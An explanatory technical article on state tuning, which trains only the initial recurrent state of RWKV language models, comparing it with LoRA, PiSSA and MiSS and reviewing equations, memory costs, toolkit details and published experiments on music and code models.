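# State tuning and parameter-efficient fine-tuning of RWKV recurrent language models

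## RWKV models and the RWKV-PEFT toolkit

State tuning adapts a recurrent language model by training only the starting value of its memory and leaving all its weights unchanged. This produces a small file that a user loads into the model before it reads any text.

The method comes from the community around RWKV, an open family of language models begun by Bo Peng, known online as BlinkDL. According to RWKV's own history, Peng started in 2020 with experiments on Transformers, the architecture behind most large language models, and released a first version in August 2021. RWKV's home page labels that history "AI-written", so its smaller details deserve some caution. The name stands for receptance, weight, key and value, quantities that reappear in the equations below. The project developed in the community of EleutherAI, an open research group, and the LF AI & Data Foundation, the Linux Foundation's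 home for AI projects, later accepted it as an incubation project. RWKV dates its entry into the Linux Foundation to 20 September 2023. In August 2026, RWKV released a new 7.2-billion-parameter model of the seventh generation, RWKV-7.

### A memory of fixed size

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each token from those before it. A Transformer keeps a pair of vectors, a key and a value, for every earlier token in every layer, and compares each new token with all of them. This key-value cache and the work of adding each token grow with the length of the text, so the work for a whole text grows with the square of its length.

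Instead of keeping a cache that grows with the text, each RWKV layer folds every token into a recurrent state of fixed size. Since the fifth generation, this state has consisted of one 64 × 64 matrix per head, where a head is a slice of the layer that works in parallel with the others. According to the table in RWKV's *State Tuning Tutorial*, the 2.9-billion-parameter RWKV-7 model has 32 layers and a width of 2560, which gives 40 heads per layer. Each layer also keeps a little information about the previous token to mix with the current one.

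Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution*, give the rule by which one head updates its state. With S_t for the state after token t, it reads:

$$S_0 = 0, \qquad S_t = S_{t-1}\left(\mathrm{diag}(w_t) - \hat{\kappa}_t^{T}(a_t \odot \hat{\kappa}_t)\right) + v_t^{T}\tilde{k}_t$$

Every letter with a small t, apart from the state itself, is a row of 64 numbers that the layer computes afresh at each token. The last term writes. The value v_t is the content to store, the replacement key k̃_t is the address to store it at, and their product is a full 64 × 64 matrix. The bracket decides what happens to the old contents. The decay w_t shrinks each column of the state by its own factor, somewhere between about 0.55 and 1. The removal key κ̂_t, scaled to length one, picks out an address whose content should go, and a_t, with entries between 0 and 1,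 sets how much of it goes in each channel. (The sign ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry.)

For a two-dimensional example, suppose the state holds the value (3, 1) at the address (1, 0), the decay is close to 1, both keys point to that address, and the new value is (0, 2). When a_t is close to 1, (0, 2) replaces the old value. When a_t is 0.5, half the old value remains, and adding (0, 2) gives (1.5, 2.5). RWKV-6 had only the decay, which fades old contents but cannot target the value stored at one key.

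To produce an output, the head reads the state:

$$p_t = \mathrm{LayerNorm}(r_t S_t^{T}) + \left(r_t \cdot (\rho \odot \tilde{k}_t)^{T}\right)v_t, \qquad o_t = (g_t \odot p_t)\,W_o$$

The receptance r_t acts as a query, and the more closely it matches an address, the more of the content stored there it retrieves. LayerNorm rescales the result to a standard size. The second term is a bonus for the current token, with learned strengths ρ, so the layer can attend to that token without storing it first. The layer then concatenates its heads, a gate g_t scales each channel, and the weight matrix W_o mixes the channels into the layer's output o_t.

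A fixed-size state limits recall. Peng and colleagues trained a tiny two-layer model with 8,192 numbers of state and tested it on looking up 256 key-value pairs in a sequence of 2,048 tokens. It got 73% right, and with a state four times as large it got 99%. The 2.9-billion-parameter model still matched the Transformer Qwen2.5-3B on a set of English benchmarks, averaging 71.5% against 71.4%, after training on less than a third as many tokens. But it scored much lower on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (55.0% against 65.7%).

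State tuning changes only the initial state S_0, which these equations set to zero. The toolkit's other methods keep S_0 = 0 and change weight matrices such as W_o.

### Why not train every weight

Full fine-tuning updates all the weights on new examples. This requires memory for each weight's gradient (the direction in which to nudge it) and, with the usual optimisers, running statistics about past gradients. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) reports that fully fine-tuning GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, takes 1.2 terabytes of GPU memory. Every adapted copy is also as large as the original, so a hundred versions of GPT-3 would fill about 35 terabytes of storage. Even small models can run out of memory on hobbyists' hardware. According to RWKV's *Fine-tuning* page, this happens when the 1.6-billion-parameter RWKV-6 model is fully fine-tuned on a 24-gigabyte graphics card.

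Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) is the common name for methods that train a small number of parameters and freeze the rest. Hu and colleagues' own method, LoRA, is the best known. It rests on a guess about fine-tuning, namely that the change it makes to a weight matrix has low rank: a few independent directions are enough to describe it. LoRA therefore writes the adapted matrix as

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

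where W_0 is the original matrix, frozen, and B and A are two thin matrices that meet in a narrow middle dimension, the rank r. A square matrix of width 2560 contains 6,553,600 numbers. At rank 8, B is 2560 × 8 and A is 8 × 2560, so LoRA trains 40,960 numbers, one for every 160 in the original.

A starts with random entries and B with zeros. Their product is zero, and the model behaves at first exactly as it did before. After training, a user can add BA into W_0, which leaves a model no slower than the original, or keep it as a separate file and swap it for another. Hu and colleagues cut GPT-3's training memory to 350 gigabytes this way, and the file for one task to 35 megabytes. Quality held up. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, LoRA brought the small model RoBERTa-base to an average of 87.2 by training 0.3 million parameters, against 86.4 for full fine-tuning of all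 125 million. (Hu and colleagues took the full fine-tuning scores from earlier papers, so the small lead may owe something to differences in set-up.)

### PiSSA and MiSS

The gradient for A passes through B, which starts at zero, so A's gradient is zero at the first step and only B changes. Meng, Wang and Zhang (2024), in *PiSSA*, blame this initialization for LoRA's slow progress early in training. They change only the adapter's initial values and keep its shape.

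Those contents come from the singular value decomposition, which factors any matrix as W = USVᵀ. The matrix turns its input, stretches it along perpendicular axes, and turns it again. The singular values, listed in S from largest to smallest, are the amounts of stretching. PiSSA puts the r largest singular values and their directions into B and A, and freezes the rest of W.

For example, the matrix diag(5, 1) stretches the first axis by 5 and leaves the second unchanged. At rank 1, PiSSA's B is the column (√5, 0) and its A is the row (√5, 0), so the adapter starts as diag(5, 0) and the frozen remainder is diag(0, 1). LoRA freezes all of diag(5, 1) and starts its adapter at zero. Both sums equal diag(5, 1), so neither method changes the output before training. If fitting the examples requires a larger top-left entry, both of PiSSA's factors get a gradient scaled by √5 in the first training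 step, while LoRA updates only B, in proportion to a random entry of A. If it requires a change only in the bottom-right entry, PiSSA's gradient is exactly zero because both factors have a zero in that position, while LoRA can still update B.

In supervised training, where the model learns to reproduce example answers, the large components seem to be a good choice. Meng and colleagues trained three 7-billion-parameter Transformers on mathematics and tested them on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. PiSSA beat LoRA on all three, by 10.8 points on LLaMA 2, 5.2 on Mistral and 3.0 on Gemma. They ran both methods at only one learning rate, 2 × 10⁻⁵, which weakens the comparison because a method with small initial gradients would gain most from a higher rate.

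MiSS, short for matrix shard sharing, comes from Jiale Kang, the author of RWKV-PEFT. Kang and Yin (2024), in *Balancing LoRA Performance and Efficiency with Simple Shard Sharing*, do away with the second trained matrix:

$$W = W_0 + \mathrm{expand}(D)$$

D is a small matrix that starts at zero, and "expand" repeats its entries until they fill the shape of W_0. In practice the software cuts the input into r blocks, sums each block, and multiplies the r sums by D, so it never builds the large matrix. For a 2560 × 2560 matrix with r = 16, each block covers 160 inputs and D contains 40,960 numbers, as many as LoRA trains at rank 8. MiSS can thus reach twice LoRA's rank with the same number of parameters, but its correction treats all 160 inputs in a block alike. One can also see MiSS as LoRA with A fixed to a pattern of ones and zeros. Since that pattern is not zero, D gets a useful gradient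 from the first step.

Kang and Yin tested RWKV, which is rare in this literature. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on GSM8K and the harder MATH set after fine-tuning. For each model, all three methods trained the same number of parameters.

| Method | RWKV-6 7B, GSM8K | RWKV-6 7B, MATH | RWKV-7 3B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 38.13 | 6.06 | 55.64 |
| PiSSA | 40.48 | 6.12 | 57.16 |
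| MiSS | 41.73 | 6.52 | 58.22 |

The methods rank in the same order in every column, though the choice of method matters less than whether the model is fine-tuned at all. RWKV-7 solved 44.35% of GSM8K before fine-tuning. LoRA raised that by 11.3 points, and MiSS scored 2.6 points higher than LoRA. On LLaMA 2 7B, the gap between LoRA and MiSS was wider, at 7.4 points. Kang and Yin report averages over two or three runs (the set-up and the table caption give different numbers) without the spread between runs, and they too used one learning rate for every method in the main experiments. MiSS also trained RWKV-6 about 10% faster than LoRA on one graphics card, but less than 3% faster on four.

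### The toolkit in 2026

Kang publishes the toolkit, *RWKV-PEFT*, on GitHub under the name Joluck and presents it as the official implementation of parameter-efficient fine-tuning for RWKV. In March 2026 the setting that selects a method took three values: state, lora and miss. Kang first called the third method Bone, then DiSHA, and older scripts and guides still use both names.

The toolkit has two other features that affect what a user can train at home. It can quantise the frozen weights, storing them at lower precision either as 8-bit integers (int8) or in nf4, a 4-bit format whose sixteen levels suit the bell-shaped distribution of typical weights. It can also train on long texts in chunks. With a target length of 2,048 tokens and a chunk length of 512, for example, the software processes four chunks in turn, and the recurrent state carries information forward from the earlier text.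 A Transformer would need a growing cache to do the same.

RWKV warns that the latest version of RWKV-PEFT no longer includes ready-made PiSSA scripts and that users must set the method up by hand to match Hugging Face's PEFT library. The README's feature summary and memory tables still mention PiSSA. RWKV's *PiSSA Fine-Tuning Tutorial* keeps the old script but doesn't explain why the scripts were removed from the toolkit. Merging a PiSSA adapter requires both the trained adapter and a record of its initial contents, because the software must subtract the initial part from the original weights before adding the trained part.

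It still says that PiSSA converges faster and performs better than LoRA. The results above support that for supervised training, but *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that PiSSA performed far worse than LoRA in reinforcement learning. The study, part of a project called PeRL, compared more than twelve methods. A model writes several answers to a mathematics problem, a program marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the better answers more likely. The starting point was a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model that averaged 40.5% on six mathematics benchmarks. LoRA raised this average to 42.5%, MiSS to 43.4%, full fine-tuning to 44.9%, and DoRA, a LoRA variant that trains the size and direction of the weights separately, to 46.6%. PiSSA lowered it from 40.5% to 0.2%.

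Yin and colleagues attribute the collapse to a mismatch: reinforcement learning mostly adjusts a matrix away from its largest components, while PiSSA concentrates training on them. The diag(5, 1) example is a simple case of this problem. The mismatch doesn't explain why MiLoRA, which starts its adapter from the smallest components, also failed, at 18.0%. Yin and colleagues therefore add a second mechanism, in which MiLoRA's initial contents are so close to zero that the gradient soon pulls training back to the large components. A simpler possibility is that PiSSA's larger gradients needed a smaller learning rate, but the paper tabulates learning-rate trials only for LoRA.

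The result for MiSS is much less dramatic. On the small model, it led LoRA by 0.9 points at rank 32, but LoRA overtook it at rank 16 with 43.9%. On a 7-billion-parameter model, MiSS scored 53.4%, below LoRA's 54.8%, although the PeRL paper describes the advantage of such variants as consistent across sizes. The PeRL and MiSS papers also share authors, including Kang and Qingyu Yin, the first author of the PeRL paper. These results give no reason to prefer MiSS to LoRA for reinforcement learning. PiSSA's collapse is far too large to attribute to settings such as rank, but both models in the comparison were Transformers. It is therefore worth testing PiSSA on a small RWKV run first, since the adapter's algebra carries over to RWKV but the gradients that reach it may not.

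## How state tuning works and what it costs

To tune a state, the software gives every head in every layer its own 64 × 64 matrix of trainable numbers in place of the usual zeros, and freezes all the weights of the base model. Training then repeats four steps:

1. Take an example text and start each head from its current S_0.
2. Run the frozen model over the text. At each position the model assigns some probability p to the token that really comes next, and the loss is the average of −log p. (A probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, a probability of 0.9 only 0.11.)
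3. Trace the loss back through the network to find out, for every number in S_0, whether raising or lowering it would reduce the loss.
4. Change S_0 a little in that direction and leave the weights alone.

At the end the software writes the matrices to disk, and the result is the state file.

The third step has to go backwards along the recurrence. Write G_t for the bracket in the RWKV-7 update rule, which determines how much of the old state survives token t. Unrolling the rule from the first token gives

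$$S_t = S_0\,G_1G_2\cdots G_t \;+\; \sum_{i=1}^{t} v_i^{T}\tilde{k}_i\,G_{i+1}\cdots G_t$$

The sum contains everything that the text itself has written. S_0 appears only in the first term, so an error at token t reaches it through the same product of factors. If E_t is the error signal that enters the state when the head reads it at token t, then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial S_0} = \sum_t E_t\,(G_1G_2\cdots G_t)^{T}$$

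In the lowest layer, the keys, values and decays depend only on the tokens, so S_0 can change what that layer reads but not what it writes or erases. What the layer reads affects its output, which the layers above use to compute their own keys, values and decays. A trained S_0 can therefore alter how most of the network processes a text.

### The recipe

For state tuning, RWKV recommends a learning rate, or step size, that starts at 10⁻² and falls to 10⁻⁴. It advises against going above 10⁻⁴ for the toolkit's other methods. Bo Peng recommends lowering the rate from 1 to 0.01 for the version of state tuning in RWKV's main training code, according to the code's README as reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *RWKV-LM* page as of March 2025. In *Adaptable Symbolic Music Infilling with MIDI-RWKV*, Zhou-Zheng and Pasquier (2025) kept the rate at 5 × 10⁻² while tuning a small music model.

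Such large steps may be needed because S_0 starts at zero and has to grow large enough to have an effect alongside what the model adds to the same matrix as it reads the text. Adam, the usual optimiser, changes each number by roughly the learning rate at every step, however small the gradient, so a thousand steps at 10⁻⁴ can change a number by about 0.1 at most.

RWKV also advises keeping the training texts as short as possible and suggests starting with 512 tokens. Its demonstration uses very short examples full of emojis, and RWKV attributes the tuned model's replies to the examples' brevity and emojis. This style is easy to tune for because a pretrained model has already learned how people use emojis, and S_0 only has to push it towards using them. Zhou-Zheng and Pasquier expect state tuning to work best in such cases. They think it brings out what the weights already contain and does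 not teach the model new information.

### Using a state file

A user can merge a state file into the base model or mount it separately in a program such as RWKV Runner or Ai00. The RWKV project recommends mounting. Merging stores the trained matrices beside the base model's unchanged weights, and the inference software loads the matrices as the starting state. This differs from merging a LoRA adapter, which changes the weights themselves, because no existing weight can absorb S_0.

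However the user loads it, a state file works only with the model it was trained on. In RWKV's example, a state trained on RWKV-6-World-3B-v3 takes effect only if the user starts that same model. The base model's weights determine which addresses the receptance r_t looks up in the state and how later layers use the content. A model of a different size has state matrices that differ in number or shape. A model of the same size but with unrelated weights could load the file without an error and still read meaningless values from it.

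A tuned state adds no computation per token, because the model has to start from some S_0 anyway, and multiplying a matrix of trained numbers takes as long as multiplying a matrix of zeros. By contrast, the model has to process a written prompt once before the real text, unless someone has saved the state the prompt produces. Switching tasks means copying a few megabytes. Zhou-Zheng and Pasquier point out one disadvantage compared with LoRA, which is that a user can combine several LoRA adapters in one model but not several tuned states.

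### Size and memory

The size of a state file follows from the shape of the model. A layer of width D has D/64 heads, each with 64 × 64 numbers, which makes 64D numbers per layer. For the whole model,

$$\text{numbers in } S_0 = \text{layers} \times \text{width} \times 64$$

The state of the 2.9-billion-parameter RWKV-7 model has 32 × 2560 × 64 = 5,242,880 numbers, about 0.2% as many as the model has weights. At 16 bits each, they take up 10.5 MB. The RWKV-6 state files that cgisky shares in *ai00_rwkv_x060* have the sizes this formula predicts: 6.29 MB for the 1.6-billion-parameter model, 10.5 MB for the 3-billion and 16.8 MB for the 7-billion. The 7-billion model in the same folder takes up 15.3 GB, about 900 times as much as its state. The match also indicates that the files contain only the matrices, because adding each layer's information about the previous token would bring the 10.5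 MB file to about 10.8 MB.

Users can choose LoRA's rank, but they cannot enlarge the state for a harder task. At rank 8, LoRA also trains 64D parameters per layer if it adapts the four square matrices that produce the receptance, key, value and output, so the two methods can train the same number of parameters at any model width.

Savings in training memory are smaller than the parameter count would suggest. Joluck measured them on a 24 GB graphics card, with one 1,024-token text at a time and LoRA at rank 64. The table also includes figures from RWKV's tutorial for quantised state tuning of RWKV-6.

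| Model and precision of the frozen weights | State tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| RWKV-7 2.9B, 16-bit | 8.2 GB | 8.8 GB |
| RWKV-7 2.9B, int8 | 5.7 GB | 6.7 GB |
| RWKV-7 2.9B, nf4 | 4.7 GB | 5.7 GB |
| RWKV-6 7B, 16-bit | 18.1 GB | 23.7 GB |
| RWKV-6 7B, quantised | 11.9 GB (int8), 8.5 GB (nf4) | 14.9 GB |

At 16 bits, the frozen weights of the 2.9-billion-parameter model occupy 5.8 GB. The gradient must also pass through every layer to reach the lowest layer's S_0, so the software has to store or recompute intermediate results, as it does for LoRA. S_0 needs little memory by comparison, less than 0.1 GB including its gradient and the optimiser's statistics.

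The number of trained parameters doesn't explain much of the remaining gap either. MiSS at rank 32 trains a quarter as many parameters per square matrix as LoRA at rank 64, yet both used 8.8 GB. A more likely cause is that training weights requires keeping the inputs of each adapted matrix to compute its gradient, while passing an error back through a frozen matrix requires only the matrix itself.

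The saving on the 7-billion-parameter model looks more useful, since LoRA there nearly fills the card's memory and, according to RWKV, runs out at a batch size of 8. Quantising the weights saves more than switching from LoRA to state tuning, though, as quantised LoRA takes 14.9 GB, less than state tuning with 16-bit weights. The tables behind the RWKV-6 figures also disagree slightly. The tutorial gives 17.8 GB rather than 18.1 GB for state tuning the 7-billion-parameter model, and 8.7 GB rather than 9.4 GB for the 3-billion-parameter model, so the RWKV-7 rows are the safer comparison. The advantage disappears on the smallest models. With nf4 weights, the 0.1-billion-parameter model needed 2.5 GB for state tuning and 2.4 GB for LoRA.

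State tuning does not automatically save memory. Peng warned in the README that the state tuning code there was unoptimised and used as much memory as full fine-tuning. State tuning was also only slightly faster than LoRA when Zhou-Zheng and Pasquier tuned their music model. Training the state's 294,912 parameters took about 4 minutes, and training a LoRA adapter of similar size took about 4.5.

### State tuning as prompt tuning

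The RWKV project describes state tuning as "equivalent to the most thorough prompt tuning". Prompt tuning trains a few artificial input vectors and puts them in front of the real text. Prefix tuning, in its original form, adds separate trained vectors at every layer. Both methods leave the model's weights frozen.

For every prefix, there is an initial state that has the same effect on a recurrent model's outputs, because the model's past affects its future only through its recurrent state. If someone runs the model over a prefix, copies the resulting state and later starts from that copy, the outputs will be the same as if the model had just read the prefix.

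Galim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of State Space Models*, prove this for S4, an early member of a family of recurrent models related to RWKV, and work out when the reverse holds. Each channel of S4 has a state h of H numbers and follows

$$h_t = A h_{t-1} + B x_t, \qquad y_t = C h_t$$

where A is diagonal and, unlike RWKV-7's factors, stays the same for every token. Starting from zero, a prefix p_1, …, p_M leaves behind the state

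$$h_0^{*} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} A^{M-m} B\,p_m$$

Setting the initial state to this value replaces the prefix. However, a prefix cannot always produce a chosen initial state. It can only produce linear combinations of the M vectors B, AB, A²B and so on, and spanning a space of H dimensions takes H independent vectors. Galim and colleagues show that when the entries of A all differ and none of the entries of B is zero, a prefix can produce every state if and only if M ≥ H.

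In two dimensions, with A = diag(0.9, 0.5) and B = (1, 1), a prefix of length one reaches only states of the form (p, p), but a prefix of length two can reach any state. For example, p_1 = 2.5 and p_2 = −1.25 give (1, 0).

The proof doesn't cover RWKV, but unrolling the update rule gives a similar limit. Each token adds one product v_i^T k̃_i, a matrix of rank one, and the later factors cannot raise its rank. After M tokens, a head's state has rank at most M. A ten-token prompt can therefore produce a state of rank ten at most, while a trained 64 × 64 S_0 can have rank 64. Prompt tuning is also restricted because each artificial token feeds all the layers at once. In the 2.9-billion-parameter model, each such token has 2,560 trainable numbers, so it would take 2,048 tokens just to match the 5.2 million numbers in S_0.

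Real text is more restricted still, because every token must come from a fixed vocabulary. RWKV's vocabulary has 65,536 entries, so each token holds at most 16 bits, the same as each number in a state file. There are as many possible state files as there are possible texts of 5.2 million tokens. A trained state therefore need not correspond to any prompt that a person could write or read, and there may be no text that sums up what it does.

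State tuning is not quite equivalent to adding a prefix. It can reach states that no ordinary prefix can. However, S_0 alone cannot copy a prefix exactly in RWKV, because a real prefix also leaves each layer with information about the previous token, which the state files omit.

A method with a wider reach doesn't always get better results. On Mamba, a newer relative of S4 whose factors depend on the token, Galim and colleagues found that training the initial state beat prefix tuning on five of seven GLUE tasks. It lost on RTE and MRPC, which have the fewest training examples. The gap was 0.6 points on MRPC and either 0.7 or 2.7 on RTE, for which the paper gives two different prefix tuning scores. Overfitting would explain the losses, but the gaps are small enough to be noise.

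The comparison with prompts also makes state tuning seem more capable than it is. In a Transformer, a prefix stays in the key-value cache, where every later token can attend to it. In a recurrent model, it affects later tokens only through the state. Galim and colleagues use their proposition to argue that prompt and prefix tuning do poorly on state space models because a prefix can, at best, produce a good initial state. State tuning sets the initial state directly, which avoids the restrictions on prefixes, but it is still limited to what changing the initial state can achieve.

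### How the initial state fades

The main restriction is visible in the first term of the unrolled rule, where S_0 picks up another factor with every token. Kang, Galim and colleagues (2025), in *State-offset Tuning*, make the same point about state space models (Wonjun Kang is a different person from Jiale Kang, the toolkit's author). In S4 the initial state carries the coefficient Aᵗ, and in Mamba a product of t factors that depend on the text. If every factor kept the same fraction of the old state, the remainder of S_0 would shrink as follows:

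| Fraction kept per token | After 100 tokens | After 500 tokens | After 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | 0.7% | below 0.001% |
| 0.999 | 90% | 61% | 14% |
| 0.9999 | 99% | 95% | 82% |

These fractions are illustrations, and a small difference between them determines whether S_0 lasts for a paragraph or a long document. In RWKV-7, a column whose decay stayed at the lower limit of about 0.55 would lose 99.7% of its initial content within ten tokens. Peng notes in the README that decays can also come so close to 1 that the software should store them and the state as 32-bit numbers.

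A single token can also erase whatever S_0 held at the address that the token's removal key selects. How long a trained state lasts therefore depends on the text that follows, and parts of the state at addresses that no later key selects may last much longer than the rest.

Training can compensate to some extent by making S_0 larger. But with a decay factor of 0.99 per token, a state ten times as large lasts only about 230 tokens longer before it fades to the same level, and until then it may outweigh the first tokens of the text. The behaviour S_0 causes can also persist after S_0 has faded. If S_0 makes a model answer its first question with emojis, those emojis become part of the text, and the model will tend to continue in the same style. This effect helps with tone and format more than with an instruction that first becomes relevant 3,000 tokens later.

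The product of factors also appears in the gradient. With a factor of 0.99 per token, an error at token 500 reaches S_0 at 0.7% of its strength, so the end of a long example has very little effect on the state's training. This may be why RWKV recommends short texts, although cgisky's file names indicate a context of 2,048 tokens. Kang and colleagues' state-offset tuning removes the coefficient by adding a trained constant at every token.

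### Earlier trained initial states

The idea predates RWKV by decades. Zhou-Zheng and Pasquier trace it to the 1990s and cite 1995 work in which Mikel Forcada and Rafael Carrasco trained the initial state of a recurrent network that was learning regular languages, which are sets of strings that a machine with finitely many states can recognise. Such a machine has a start state, so it made sense for the network to learn one too. *Trainable Initial State RNN*, a later add-on for the Keras library, made the option available for ordinary recurrent networks. It replaces the default initial state of zeros with variables that the network learns together with its weights.

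Peng tried a trainable initial state in RWKV but dropped it, reporting in the README (as copied on Ecosyste.ms) that it was "useless when using LayerNorm". Peng suspects that LayerNorm already gives the model a better initial state than RMSNorm, a simpler rescaling method. This finding seems to concern models whose weights are training at the same time, so it doesn't contradict state tuning. In pretraining, a single S_0 has to work for every kind of document, and the weights can learn any default behaviour it might have supplied. State tuning freezes the weights and trains S_0 for one task.

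People were sharing state files for RWKV by mid-2024. Those from cgisky, for single-round question answering in Chinese and English, have the date 16 May 2024 in their filenames. On 3 August, BlinkDL (2024) deleted a line from *rwkv-6-misc* that had directed readers to another folder for "current state-tuned states". Users have since published others, such as the state in *RWKV States* for a 3-billion-parameter model, tuned on questions to be answered from retrieved passages.

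## What experiments show about state tuning

A preprint of April 2025 reports large gains on benchmarks from state tuning a 7-billion-parameter RWKV-7 text model. Plain state tuning raises the model's MMLU score from 69.1% to 76.0% and its GSM8K score from 78.0% to 85.8%. Three variants score higher. Two enlarge the state matrices to 512 × 512, and one of these also uses a modified form of backpropagation. The third adjusts the state at every token with guidance from a 70-billion-parameter model.

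None of these gains count as evidence. According to a footnote to the table, the benchmark was still running and only the baseline scores are valid. The scores for plain state tuning also look calculated rather than measured. On all four benchmarks they equal the baseline times 1.1, and the preprint describes this 10% improvement as "as designed". It also gives the MMLU gain as 6.91 points, exactly a tenth of the 69.1 baseline, although the table reports scores to only one decimal place.

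As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a controlled comparison of state tuning and LoRA on an RWKV text model. There is some indirect evidence that the starting state matters. Peng and colleagues tested RWKV-7 on LAMBADA, where a model predicts the last word of a passage. Scores improved greatly when an end-of-text marker came before the passage, most of all for the 0.1-billion-parameter model. Reading the marker replaces the zero state before the passage begins, but the marker may also help because the model retains the first token poorly. Either way, a fair test of state tuning would have to include the marker in the baseline, since it adds only one token and requires no training.

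The controlled experiments that do exist used an RWKV model for music, text models that mix recurrent layers with attention, and Mamba.

### Filling in missing music

Zhou-Zheng and Pasquier built MIDI-RWKV, a 35-million-parameter RWKV-7 model, and trained it on about a million music files to fill in missing bars using the music around them. They then adapted it to the melodies of 99 pop songs and tested it on 810 other songs from the same collection. They compared state tuning with LoRA at rank 4, which trains about as many parameters (331,000), and at rank 32, which trains 2.7 million.

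The table gives the scores for filling in eight bars. Content preservation measures how closely the pitches follow those of the original passage over time, and groove similarity measures how often notes start at the same positions in the bar. The entropy difference compares how widely the notes in each version are spread over the twelve pitch classes, so lower is better.

| Model | Content preservation | Groove similarity | Entropy difference |
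|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.287 | 0.884 | 0.314 |
| LoRA, rank 4 | 0.302 | 0.885 | 0.275 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 0.310 | 0.883 | 0.261 |
| State tuning | 0.352 | 0.908 | 0.244 |

State tuning's lead is statistically significant in all three columns. The methods did equally well on a fourth measure, which counts exact matches between notes.

Zhou-Zheng and Pasquier repeated state tuning twice with different sets of 99 songs. At eight bars, the three runs scored between 0.348 and 0.352 on content preservation, far above either LoRA adapter. The two-bar result is less certain. State tuning scored 0.351 in the main comparison, against 0.341 for rank-32 LoRA, but only 0.332 and 0.337 in the two repeat runs. LoRA was run only once at each rank, with one learning rate, so it is unknown how much its scores would vary.

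Surprisingly, the lead is larger on the longer task. If S_0 simply faded as the model read, it should help least with eight missing bars, where the model first reads 32 bars of context, compared with eight for the two-bar task. Zhou-Zheng and Pasquier also recorded the recurrent state during 50 runs of the two-bar task and found that the tuned model's state stayed far from the base model's throughout. This doesn't prove that S_0 itself survived, since the states will also differ because the upper layers store different content and the two models write different notes. But it does show that the effect of state tuning can outlast a short context.

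The results were similar on four other collections: piano pop, 1980s video-game music, folk tunes, and a set of waltzes with only four training files. State tuning preserved content best on all four at every length, though not always by a significant margin. On the folk tunes, rank-32 LoRA came close at eight bars (0.698 against 0.721), while rank-4 LoRA did no better than the base model. On the video-game music, all three fine-tuned models lost some of the rhythm at eight bars. Groove similarity fell from 0.828 to 0.797 with state tuning and to 0.79 with LoRA.

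In a listening test, 28 people each heard four versions of five pieces and ranked the versions of each piece. The original music had an average rank of 2.06, state tuning 2.36, the base model 2.78 and rank-4 LoRA 2.81. The difference between state tuning and LoRA was significant (p = 0.034), but the 140 rankings come from only 28 listeners and ten pieces, and listeners agreed significantly on just six of the ten. The test did not include rank-32 LoRA, the stronger competitor on most of the eight-bar measures.

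### Programming problems on hybrid models

The largest credible gain for text comes from *S0 Tuning* (Young, 2026), which used hybrid models. One of them, Qwen3.5-4B, has 24 recurrent GatedDeltaNet layers and 8 attention layers. GatedDeltaNet's update is close to RWKV-7's, but it has one decay factor per head instead of one per column.

Young used HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems with automatic tests. The frozen model attempted the first 80, and Young kept at most one passing solution for each, about 48 in all. State tuning on these solutions took three minutes. On the other 84 problems, the model's score rose from 48.8% to 72.2%, averaged over ten training runs. LoRA reached 61.5%, and its results varied three times as much from run to run.

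The gap of almost 11 points amounts to nine of the 84 problems. Young gives a p-value below 0.001, but that reflects variation between training runs on the same problems, and a different set of problems could produce a larger or smaller gap. The improvement over the base model is more than twice as large, so it is more reliable.

Much of that improvement probably comes from abilities the model already had. The model wrote the training solutions itself, and without tuning it solved 69.4% of the test problems within ten attempts, nearly as many as the tuned model solved on the first attempt. Young also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, which hurt the larger ones more. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 scored only 32.1% before tuning, less than the 4-billion-parameter model, and 76.1% after it. Some of the gain may therefore be performance regained after reasoning was switched off.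 But state tuning did more than make the model's usual answer more reliable, since it also raised the share of problems solved within ten attempts to 88.5%. LoRA lowered that share slightly, to 66.7%.

Young explains the effect as a small initial push that the generated text then amplifies. When Young compared the model's predictions with and without the tuned S_0, the relative difference had shrunk to 0.03% by the end of the prompt. Yet in one run, 23 of the 27 answers that tuning corrected differed from the old answers at the first character, which depends on the prediction at the end of the prompt. Because the model always picked the likeliest token, a tiny difference could change that character if the two best options were almost tied. Near-ties are plausible at the start of an answer, where a model can begin in several ways, but Young doesn't report how close the options were.

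Tuning only the first eight recurrent layers worked as well as tuning all 24 (gains of 23.8 and 22.6 points in a single run), but tuning only the last eight gave a gain of 13.1 points. This fits the idea that S_0 acts mainly by changing what later layers compute.

### How strong was the LoRA baseline?

Young's LoRA trained 4.7 million parameters, against 12.6 million for state tuning. To rule out size as the explanation, Young raised LoRA's rank from 24 to 64 to match the parameter counts. The rank-64 adapter did 15.5 points worse than no tuning, with eight of ten runs below the baseline. Young suspects overfitting, but the rank-64 runs used the same learning rate as the rank-24 runs, and their changes ranged from −41.7 to +13.1 points, so the training may instead have been unstable. The control shows that a larger LoRA adapter doesn't automatically do better, but not how well one could do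 with a suitable learning rate.

LoRA on Qwen also adapted only the eight attention layers, not the recurrent ones. On a second hybrid, FalconH1-7B, LoRA adapted both kinds, and state tuning's advantage disappeared. Over three runs, state tuning scored 71.8% and LoRA 71.4%. State tuning matched LoRA only with a suitable value for the fixed scale by which Young multiplies S_0 before use. The gain on Falcon was 31.3 points at a scale of 0.65, but only 8.3 at 0.07, the value used for Qwen. Young's sweep over scales gives the same 71.8% as the final result, so Young may have used the test problems to choose the scale.

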